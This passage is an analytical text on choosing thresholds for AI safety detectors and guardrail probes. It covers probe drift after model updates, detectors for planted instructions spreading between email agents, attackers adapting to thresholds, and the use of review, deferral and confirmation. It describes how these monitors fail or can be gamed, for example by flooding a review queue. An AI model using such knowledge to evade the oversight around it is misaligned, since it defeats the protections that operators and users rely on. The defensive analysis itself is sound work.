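A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so updating that model changes the probe's input even if users send the same requests. To measure the effect, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

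In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. The table shows some of these cases. Its ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first ratio differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.

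| Update | False-alarm rate after ÷ before | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 60.4% | 20.9% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 58.7% | 31.9% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 58.0% | 43.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 62.9% | 57.3% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
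| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26.2% | 63.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

Shire and Kim count a case as a failure if the false-alarm rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. Of the 18 cases, 11 failed, with the rate rising in ten and falling in one. A published check for outdated probes, which flags a drop of 0.05 in AUC or an AUC below 0.70, flagged none of the 18.

In all ten cases where false alarms rose, misses fell. The detector still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but the update had moved its operating point along the ROC curve. Whether this does harm depends on λ. If the invented service's detector changed as the Mistral-7B probe did, it would raise about 141,000 more false alarms a day and miss about 40 fewer harmful items. The break-even ratio is about 3,600, so an operator with a λ of 10,000 would be better off after the change. The change from v0.1 to v0.2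 would prevent about 9,400 false alarms and add 37 misses, which would leave an operator worse off if their λ is above about 250.

A shift in scores can explain why the false-alarm rate moves so far while the ranking hardly changes. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The same shift would multiply a 5% rate by about 7 and a 0.1% rate by about 37, so the lower the original rate, the larger its relative increase.

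Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim predicted the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update. In a registered test on 63 combinations of update and model layer, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when they allowed only for a shift. Among the 22 combinations in which the rate had really moved, the prediction was that close in 77.3%.

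This suggests a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check caught 91.8% of the failures and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases. The rule based on AUC caught 1.9% of the failures. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate, catching 93.6% of the failures and passing 88.6% of the other cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6% of the failures, but it also flagged almost half of the cases without a failure.

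To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim re-set it so that it again flagged 1% of the same 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In the nine cases where they tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The miss rate didn't always return to its old level. For the Mistral-7B update in the table, it was 60.4% before the update and 64.9% after the repair. The repair therefore restores the false-alarm budget, but the harm ratio implied by that budget may have changed.

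An operator who hasn't settled on λ needs to restore more than one threshold. Shire and Kim mention a security detector whose maker recalculates how scores map to false-alarm rates across the whole range at each release, so that any threshold a customer picks still gives the same false-alarm rate. Both the check and the repair also assume that no attacker can tamper with the stored prompts or the update.

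The study can't show which kinds of update are most dangerous. Eight of the nine cases that started from a base model failed, compared with only three of the nine in a second group, which mostly involved instruction-tuned models. But the two groups also differ in how the model received its prompts, and Shire and Kim chose the first group without a registered rule. Some results also depend on which activations the probe uses. When it used only the last position instead of averaging over the user's message, neither of the two rises in the second group remained, and one became a fall.

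In smaller experiments, fine-tuning one model on safety data moved its probe's false-alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as fine-tuning it on general instructions did. The largest changes came after 25 training steps. These results come from one model and one training run per dataset, but they suggest that an update meant to make a model safer can move the probe's false-alarm rate further from its target than an ordinary update.

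Replacing the detector also requires a new threshold. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained seven detectors to decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The best thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, so a threshold copied from one detector to another could be badly wrong. Thresholds carried over well when the detector and data source stayed the same. Choosing them on validation data instead of test data lowered F1 by at most 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1.

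### New kinds of harmless traffic

False alarms can also rise when no model has changed. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests a detector meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between email agents. The detector flags replies whose wording closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two language models and chose, for each model, a threshold that flagged none of them. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, these thresholds flagged 15 (7.81%) for one model and 69 (35.94%) for the other.

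Sampling error can't explain this. If the new replies had come from the same source as the old ones, a threshold above all 192 harmless scores would have had a false-alarm rate of at most 1.6%, with 95% confidence. The new replies answered differently worded requests and drew on emails in a different format, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

The strict threshold also detected few harmful replies. One model spread the instructions in 19 replies, of which the strict threshold detected 1 and the default threshold detected 11. The other model never spread them. In an earlier test, where old and new replies shared request templates, the strict threshold caused no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies.

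Half of Xiao's harmless tasks required the agent to quote an email or reuse a template, which the detector mistakes for spreading. Ordinary office email would probably produce fewer false alarms. But the experiment shows the danger of resetting a threshold on stored prompts alone, since they represent only the traffic from when the operator collected them. Shire and Kim cite another study in which resetting the threshold worked only when the harmless inputs came from the same population the operator had first used to set it.

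### When harm becomes more or less common

If only the prevalence changes, the detector's two error rates stay where they were, but the best threshold moves. Calibrated scores become wrong in a predictable way. When prevalence changes from π to π′, the correct odds for every item are

new odds = old odds · [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose the harmful items in the invented service rise from 100 to 1,000 a day. An item that the detector scores at 0.5% now has a 4.8% chance of being harmful. The operator can correct the scores with this formula or divide the threshold by about ten, which has nearly the same effect. Statistical methods can detect such a shift and correct for it, but they assume that harmful items still look as they did before, which isn't true in a sudden wave of one new kind of misuse.

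An operator can't tell from the number of flags alone what has changed. At operating point B, the service normally flags 2,084 items a day. It would flag about 2,838 if a wave of misuse raised the number of harmful items to 1,000, or if prevalence stayed the same and a new kind of harmless request raised the false-alarm rate from 0.20% to 0.28%. The wave of misuse calls for a lower threshold, while the new harmless requests may call for a higher one. The operator could tell the two cases apart by reading 100 of the flagged items, because about 30 would be harmful in the first case and about 3 in the second.

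When the harmful share of traffic rises, methods that keep the share of flagged traffic constant move the threshold in the wrong direction. Shire and Kim tried one that needs no stored harmless prompts. It measures what share of unlabelled traffic exceeded the threshold before an update, then resets the threshold so that the same share exceeds it afterwards. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both times, the false-alarm rate stayed within 9% of its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% at the time of the update, the extra harmful items used up the fixed share of flags and pushed the threshold up. The false-alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the detector caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At a harmful share of 25%, it caught less than 7%.

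### Attackers who respond to the threshold

So far, we have assumed that the number of harmful items does not depend on the threshold, but it will if attackers notice how often they succeed. Suppose a successful request is worth $450 to an attacker and a blocked one costs $50 in wasted effort and a lost account. An attempt is then profitable on average only if the miss rate is above 50/(450 + 50), or 10%. Attempts are profitable at B, where 16% of harmful items get through, but not at C, where 6% do.

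If all attackers reason like this, switching from B to C prevents all 16 daily misses instead of 10, and the break-even ratio falls from 800 to 500. But the new traffic will then contain nothing harmful, so an operator who uses it to recalculate the best threshold will conclude that the detector is a waste and switch it off, which will bring the attackers back.

Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. If neither side can commit to a policy in advance, and enough people are willing to attack, the stable outcome is a mixture in which the operator applies C to 60% of accounts and B to the rest. This gives a miss rate of exactly 10%, so attackers neither gain nor lose by trying. They make 80,000/λ attempts a day, so moving all traffic from B to C would prevent misses as harmful as the 8,000 false alarms it adds, and the operator has no reason to prefer B or C.

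In this outcome, λ affects how many people attack but not the share of attempts that succeed. There are 400 attempts a day when λ is 200 and 80 when it is 1,000. In both cases 10% get through, because the attackers' gains and losses determine that rate. An operator who doesn't know λ could therefore aim for the miss rate at which attacking stops being worthwhile. But finding that rate requires knowing what a success is worth to an attacker, and few companies do.

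If the service announced that C applies to slightly more than 60% of accounts, and could commit to this even after the attacks stop, it would deter all attackers, with a daily loss of about 6,800 false alarms. Without that commitment, the daily loss is equivalent to 14,800 false alarms.

Deterrence fails against people who lose almost nothing when the service blocks them. If a blocked request costs the attacker $1 instead of $50, deterrence would require a miss rate below about 0.2%, and the rates at A, B and C are all much higher. Such attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once at B and a 71% chance at C, and one who made 100 would almost always succeed at either. Against 100 attackers a day who each make up to 100 attempts, C would stop only 0.2 more of them per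 day than B, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 39,000.

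## Reducing how much depends on the unknown ratio

An operator who can't determine λ can still make the outcome depend on it less. The easiest step is to check whether the choice of threshold changes as λ varies, because estimating λ isn't worth the effort if the choice stays the same.

### Varying the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the operator varies the uncertain inputs and notes where the best choice changes. For operating points A, B and C, it changes at λ = 62.5 and λ = 800. If the operator's best estimate of λ is 297, B remains the best choice unless the true value is less than about a fifth of that estimate or more than about 2.7 times it.

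Varying one input at a time can miss a change in which option is best. B is best as long as λ times the number of harmful items a day is between 6,250 and 80,000. With λ at 297 and 100 harmful items a day, the product is 29,700. B is still best if either λ doubles or the number of harmful items rises by 50%, but if both happen, the product is 89,100 and C is best.

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, ran such an analysis on wearable fall detectors, using recordings of 124 real falls. They treated a missed fall as 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm and chose the best threshold for each ratio. For a detector called ExtraTrees, the threshold dropped from 0.34 at a ratio of 1 to 0.18 at a ratio of 5, and was still 0.18 at 10. An operator using ExtraTrees who believes the ratio is between 5 and 10 therefore doesn't need a better estimate to set the threshold. For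 the other three detectors with graded scores, the threshold kept dropping between 5 and 10.

By the published rates, the best detector also depends on the ratio. Each recording lasts 20 minutes and contains one fall. At a ratio of 2, the harm from errors per recording is equivalent to 0.54 false alarms for a detector called QUANT and 0.73 for ExtraTrees. At a ratio of 10, it is equivalent to 1.65 for QUANT and 1.36 for ExtraTrees. The second comparison depends on only three or four falls, so it is weak evidence for ExtraTrees, but it shows why the operator should vary the detector as well as the threshold. Real falls are also much rarer than one every 20 minutes. For someone who falls once in 1,000 hours, the tested ratios of 1 to 10 are equivalent to harm ratios of 3,000 to 30,000.

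Sometimes the same thresholds are best under every weighting tested only because changing the thresholds barely affects the error rates on the test data. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a monitor that checks an AI agent's planned actions and allows them, blocks them, asks the user to confirm them or sends them back for revision. They tried 25 combinations of weights, from 1 to 20 on missed harm and from 0.1 to 5 on false alarms, and the same pair of thresholds was best every time. Fixed rules caught nearly all the unsafe plans in their data, so moving the thresholds left both error rates practically unchanged, and putting more weight on a constant error rate can't change which thresholds are best. They acknowledge that the weights would matter if the data contained more medium-risk plans.

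### What knowing λ would be worth

Suppose λ is equally likely to be 10 or 1,500. The table gives the daily costs in false alarms.

| Choice | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 1,500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 60,500 | 30,700 |
| B | 2,160 | 26,000 | 14,080 |
| C | 10,060 | 19,000 | 14,530 |
| Best point once λ is known | 900 | 19,000 | 9,950 |

The best fixed choice is B. An operator who learned λ first would use A or C instead and lower the average loss by the equivalent of 4,130 false alarms a day. This difference is the *expected value of perfect information*, and no study of λ can be worth more. It equals B's average regret, and most of it comes from the case where λ is high. If a false alarm costs $1, the information is worth about $1.5 million a year, provided the detector and the traffic stay the same.

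Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study's result is either "high" or "low" and is right 80% of the time. After a "high" result, the mean of λ is 1,202 and the operator chooses C. After a "low" result, the mean is still 308, so the operator stays with B. The average loss falls to 12,070, which makes the study worth 2,010 false alarms a day, about half the value of perfect information. A study that is right 53% of the time or less is worth nothing, because the operator would choose B after either result. The operator would move to A after a "low" result only if the study were right more than 96% of the time.

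The value of a study depends as much on the prior for λ as on the study's quality. If λ is log-uniform between 10 and 1,500, perfect information is worth only about 690 false alarms a day, because B is already the best choice over half of the distribution. If the range is 100 to 500, perfect information is worth nothing.

### Estimating λ

Experts who can't put a number on λ may still be able to judge a concrete trade, such as whether to block 8,000 more harmless requests a day to stop 10 more harmful ones. Anyone who would accept that trade puts λ at 800 or more. Asking whether they would block 1,500 more harmless requests to stop 24 more harmful ones shows whether they put λ above 62.5. The experts should answer separately before they compare reasons, so that the first answer doesn't influence the rest.

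The result can depend on how the operator combines the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put λ at 20, 200 and 5,000. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected-cost rule uses the ordinary average, 1,740, and selects C. The median, 200, and the geometric mean, 271, would both lead to B. The ordinary average is correct for the expected-cost rule when the operator measures cost in false alarms, but the highest estimate largely determines it, so the operator should examine the reasons for that estimate most closely.

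A quantitative risk model splits the harm of a miss into factors that people can study separately. In an invented example, 1% of missed requests come from someone who goes on to attempt an attack, the answer raises that person's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 per miss, so λ is 100 if a false alarm costs $1. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, λ could be anywhere from about 4 to 2,700. But all three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If each threefold range is a 90% range and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for λ is about 15 to 670. C is therefore unlikely to be the best choice, and the operator can concentrate on whether λ is above 62.5.

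A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. It can start from a limit on harm instead of a ratio. If a company accepts at most $2,000 of expected damage a day and each miss does $100 of damage, it can allow 20 misses a day. Of the points that meet this limit, B has the fewest false alarms. The company then needs to estimate the damage from a miss but not the cost of a false alarm. However, it can hardly justify a limit of $2,000 instead of $1,000 without considering how many more harmless requests the lower limit would block.

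Past decisions are another source of ranges for λ, because each past threshold implies one, as a budget does. But these ranges may reflect only habit. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about donated kidneys in the United States. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, but may skip the order for a kidney that seems hard to place. Their recorded decisions may not have been the ones they should have made.

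Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules learned from these records with medical research. It recommended keeping 62 of them, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for 8. Six of those eight took kidneys with signs of acute injury out of the normal order, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys need not do worse after a transplant. The audit was exploratory and still needs clinical review.

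Past decisions can reveal inconsistencies even if they reflect only habit. Suppose two of a company's services face the same kind of harm. At their current thresholds, preventing one more miss would add 50 false alarms in the first service and 5,000 in the second. The company can lower the first threshold to prevent one miss and raise the second to allow one more. This keeps the number of misses the same and removes 4,950 false alarms, whatever λ is. Agreement among past decisions is weaker evidence, because the same habit may explain them all.

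### A visible miss at OpenAI

A serious miss that becomes public can pressure a company to change its rule. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over concerns about violent activity but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the person linked to the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026), the company said it had seen no sign of an imminent attack, but that it would report the account under its current rules.

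In a letter to Canadian ministers quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, OpenAI described its new threshold for referring users to police as "more flexible". Users can now meet it without discussing the target, means and timing of planned violence. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* adds that mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases. OpenAI dated the change only to "several months ago", so the shooting may not have caused it, but the company promised to strengthen the criteria further in response to the shooting.

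It is also unclear whether the old threshold caused the miss. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the allegations, but if they are true, a lower threshold might have made no difference.

The shooting shows how much harm one miss can do, but λ depends on the average harm per miss. OpenAI could estimate that average only if it knew how many similar accounts it had banned that were not followed by violence. Needless reports to the police attract much less attention than a shooting, so a company that revises its rule only after visible errors will tend to report too many people.

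### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of harm

Part of the uncertainty about λ comes from averaging over harms of very different sizes. Suppose 90% of the invented service's traffic is on topics where λ is 20, and 10% is on topics where λ is 5,000. Suppose also that harm is equally common in both groups and that the detector works equally well on both.

| Policy | False alarms a day | Mild misses | Severe misses | Cost |
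|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for all traffic | 2,000 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 10,288 |
| C for all traffic | 10,000 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 13,108 |
| A for mild topics, C for severe ones | 1,450 | 36 | 0.6 | 5,170 |

Separate thresholds halve the loss from errors. They also work with a rougher estimate of λ, because C is best for the severe topics at any ratio from 800 to about 165,000. With one threshold for all traffic, the same range for severe topics gives an average ratio from 98 to about 16,500, and the best choice switches from B to C within that range.

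However, the service has to recognise the topic, and attackers will try to make severe requests look mild. Each threshold also needs its own test data, and the most severe kinds of harm usually have the fewest examples.

### Reviewing, asking and limited answers

A response that costs less than blocking can make a wrong estimate of λ less damaging. Suppose a human reviewer always judges correctly and each review costs r, measured in false alarms. For an item whose probability of harm is p, letting it through costs λp, blocking it costs 1 − p and reviewing it costs r. Review is therefore cheapest when p is between

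r / λ and 1 − r.

This band contains some values of p as long as r is below λ/(1 + λ). If r is 0.2, the service should review items with p between 2% and 80% when λ is 10, and between 0.013% and 80% when λ is 1,500. The upper threshold is the same in both cases, so λ affects which items the service lets through unread but not which ones it blocks unread.

That advantage depends on accurate reviewers. If they miss 5% of harmful items, the upper threshold from the same formula is 53% when λ is 10 and about 1.1% when λ is 1,500. At the higher ratio, the service should block many items outright because a reviewer might let a harmful one through.

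Accurate review can be worth more than knowing λ. Suppose A, B and C are thresholds on one detector. The service blocks everything that A flags and sends reviewers the 9,534 items a day that C flags but A doesn't. This leaves 500 false alarms and 6 misses, and the reviews cost as much as 1,907 false alarms, so the daily cost is 2,407 + 6λ. If λ is equally likely to be 10 or 1,500, the average is 6,937. An operator who knew λ but had no reviewers would average at least 9,950. Review remains better as long as reviewing an item costs less than about half as much as a false alarm.

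A limited answer, such as one from a weaker model, is a compromise that needs no reviewer. Suppose it removes a share s of the harm when the request is harmful and causes a share u of the cost of a false alarm when it isn't. Its expected cost is (1 − s)λp + u(1 − p). This is lower than the cost of allowing or blocking when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are between

u / (sλ) and (1 − u) / ((1 − s)λ).

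The band exists whenever s is larger than u, whatever λ is. With s = 0.8 and u = 0.2, it runs from a quarter of the odds at which the service would otherwise start to block to four times those odds. If λ could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, choosing wrongly between allowing and blocking an item exactly at the original blocking threshold could cause ten times the loss of the best choice. The limited answer would cause at most 2.2 times that loss.

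### Deferring when the right choice is unclear

Deferral can also be justified without a probability for each item. Horowitz and Lee (2026) study cases where the loss from each error is known but the data don't show which decision is right, in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*. They prove that abstaining minimises the worst-case regret if its worst-case regret is no larger than that of either error. If correct decisions incur no loss, the loss from abstaining must be no larger than the loss from a false alarm or from a miss. For any λ of 1 or more, the false alarm has the smaller or equal loss, so the operator only has to know that a miss is at least as bad.

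If abstaining is impossible, their rule blocks each unclear case with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10 and 99.9% when λ is 1,500. Like other minimax rules, this one is drastic when harm is rare.

An operator can apply the same idea to an uncertain λ. If λ is between 10 and 1,500, Elkan's threshold is between 0.067% and 9.1%. The operator can allow items below that range, block those above it and review the rest.

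Pollack and colleagues use a similar rule for placing kidneys, but they fix the ratio of harms and treat the probability as uncertain. They count leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as needlessly removing an easy one, which puts the threshold at a two-thirds chance of early acceptance. Their system decides only when the 99% confidence interval for that chance lies entirely on one side of the threshold, and otherwise defers. It combines two simple models, which together decided 93.5% of 21,574 test cases.

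The deferred cases weren't the least predictable ones. Where only one of the two models was confident enough to decide, its decision matched the outcome 57% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. A more complex model, standing in for human reviewers, was right on 70% of the deferred cases. A narrow interval means that the average for a group of similar kidneys is estimated precisely, but individual outcomes within the group can still vary widely.

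### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm an action is most useful when the harm would be an accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, because an attacker will just confirm. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model for agents that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. If "refuse" is the model's most probable answer, the system refuses the action at every threshold. Otherwise, it executes the action if the probability of "execute", divided by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", reaches a threshold.

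With the threshold at 0.68, the system asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold using the test data, but a threshold of 0.65, chosen using separate data, gave similar error rates. On an email service left out of the training data, these rates at 0.68 were 16.5% and 7.7%, respectively.

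Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.68 because it minimised the sum of the rates of missed and needless questions, which weights the two rates equally (a rate weight of 1). If one in 100 of the actions that the system doesn't refuse called for a question, this would treat a missed question as 99 times as bad as a needless one. The same criterion gave thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. These differ because the model's scores differ between services. They don't reflect the severity of an error, although Chen and colleagues present them as suited to each service's risk. An operator who wants stricter treatment of passwords has to give missed questions more weight for that service.

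Where an error would harm only the user, the operator can let the user do part of the weighing. Chen and colleagues gave the model notes on users' preferences, such as a wish to confirm every irreversible change. On pairs of cases where a note changed the right answer, the model's accuracy was 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were contradictory or out of date.

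Each extra response also adds a way to be wrong. On 200 harder cases, NEXUS detected unsafe plans fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.88, but it chose the right response out of four only 43.5% of the time. It never sent a plan back for revision, although that was the right response in 40 cases.

### When reviewers can't read everything

If reviewers can read only 2,000 items a day, they can't read all 9,534 between A and C. They could read the 1,524 between A and B, which would save the equivalent of 1,195 false alarms a day. The invented service would still have to allow or block the 8,010 items between B and C, and that choice depends, as before, on whether λ is above 800.

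The operator can find the most useful items to review by raising r in the review-band formulas until the band contains only as many items as the reviewers can read. A review avoids the expected loss from the better automatic decision, which is the smaller of λp (for letting the item through) and 1 − p (for blocking it). This benefit is largest at Elkan's threshold and falls much faster as p drops below the threshold than as it rises above it. When λ is 100, reviewing an item with a 50% chance of harm avoids as much expected loss as reviewing one with a 0.5% chance. Scarce reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on items that the service would otherwise block.

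Asking users more questions can also make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues cite research on alarm fatigue and warn that users who are routinely interrupted learn to approve even the most consequential actions without thinking. The burden of a question and its chance of catching an error therefore depend on how many questions the system asks.

The service also needs a rule for items that arrive when the review queue is full. If it lets them through, an attacker can fill the queue with harmless look-alikes and then send a harmful request. If it blocks them, the same attack blocks every legitimate request that needs review.
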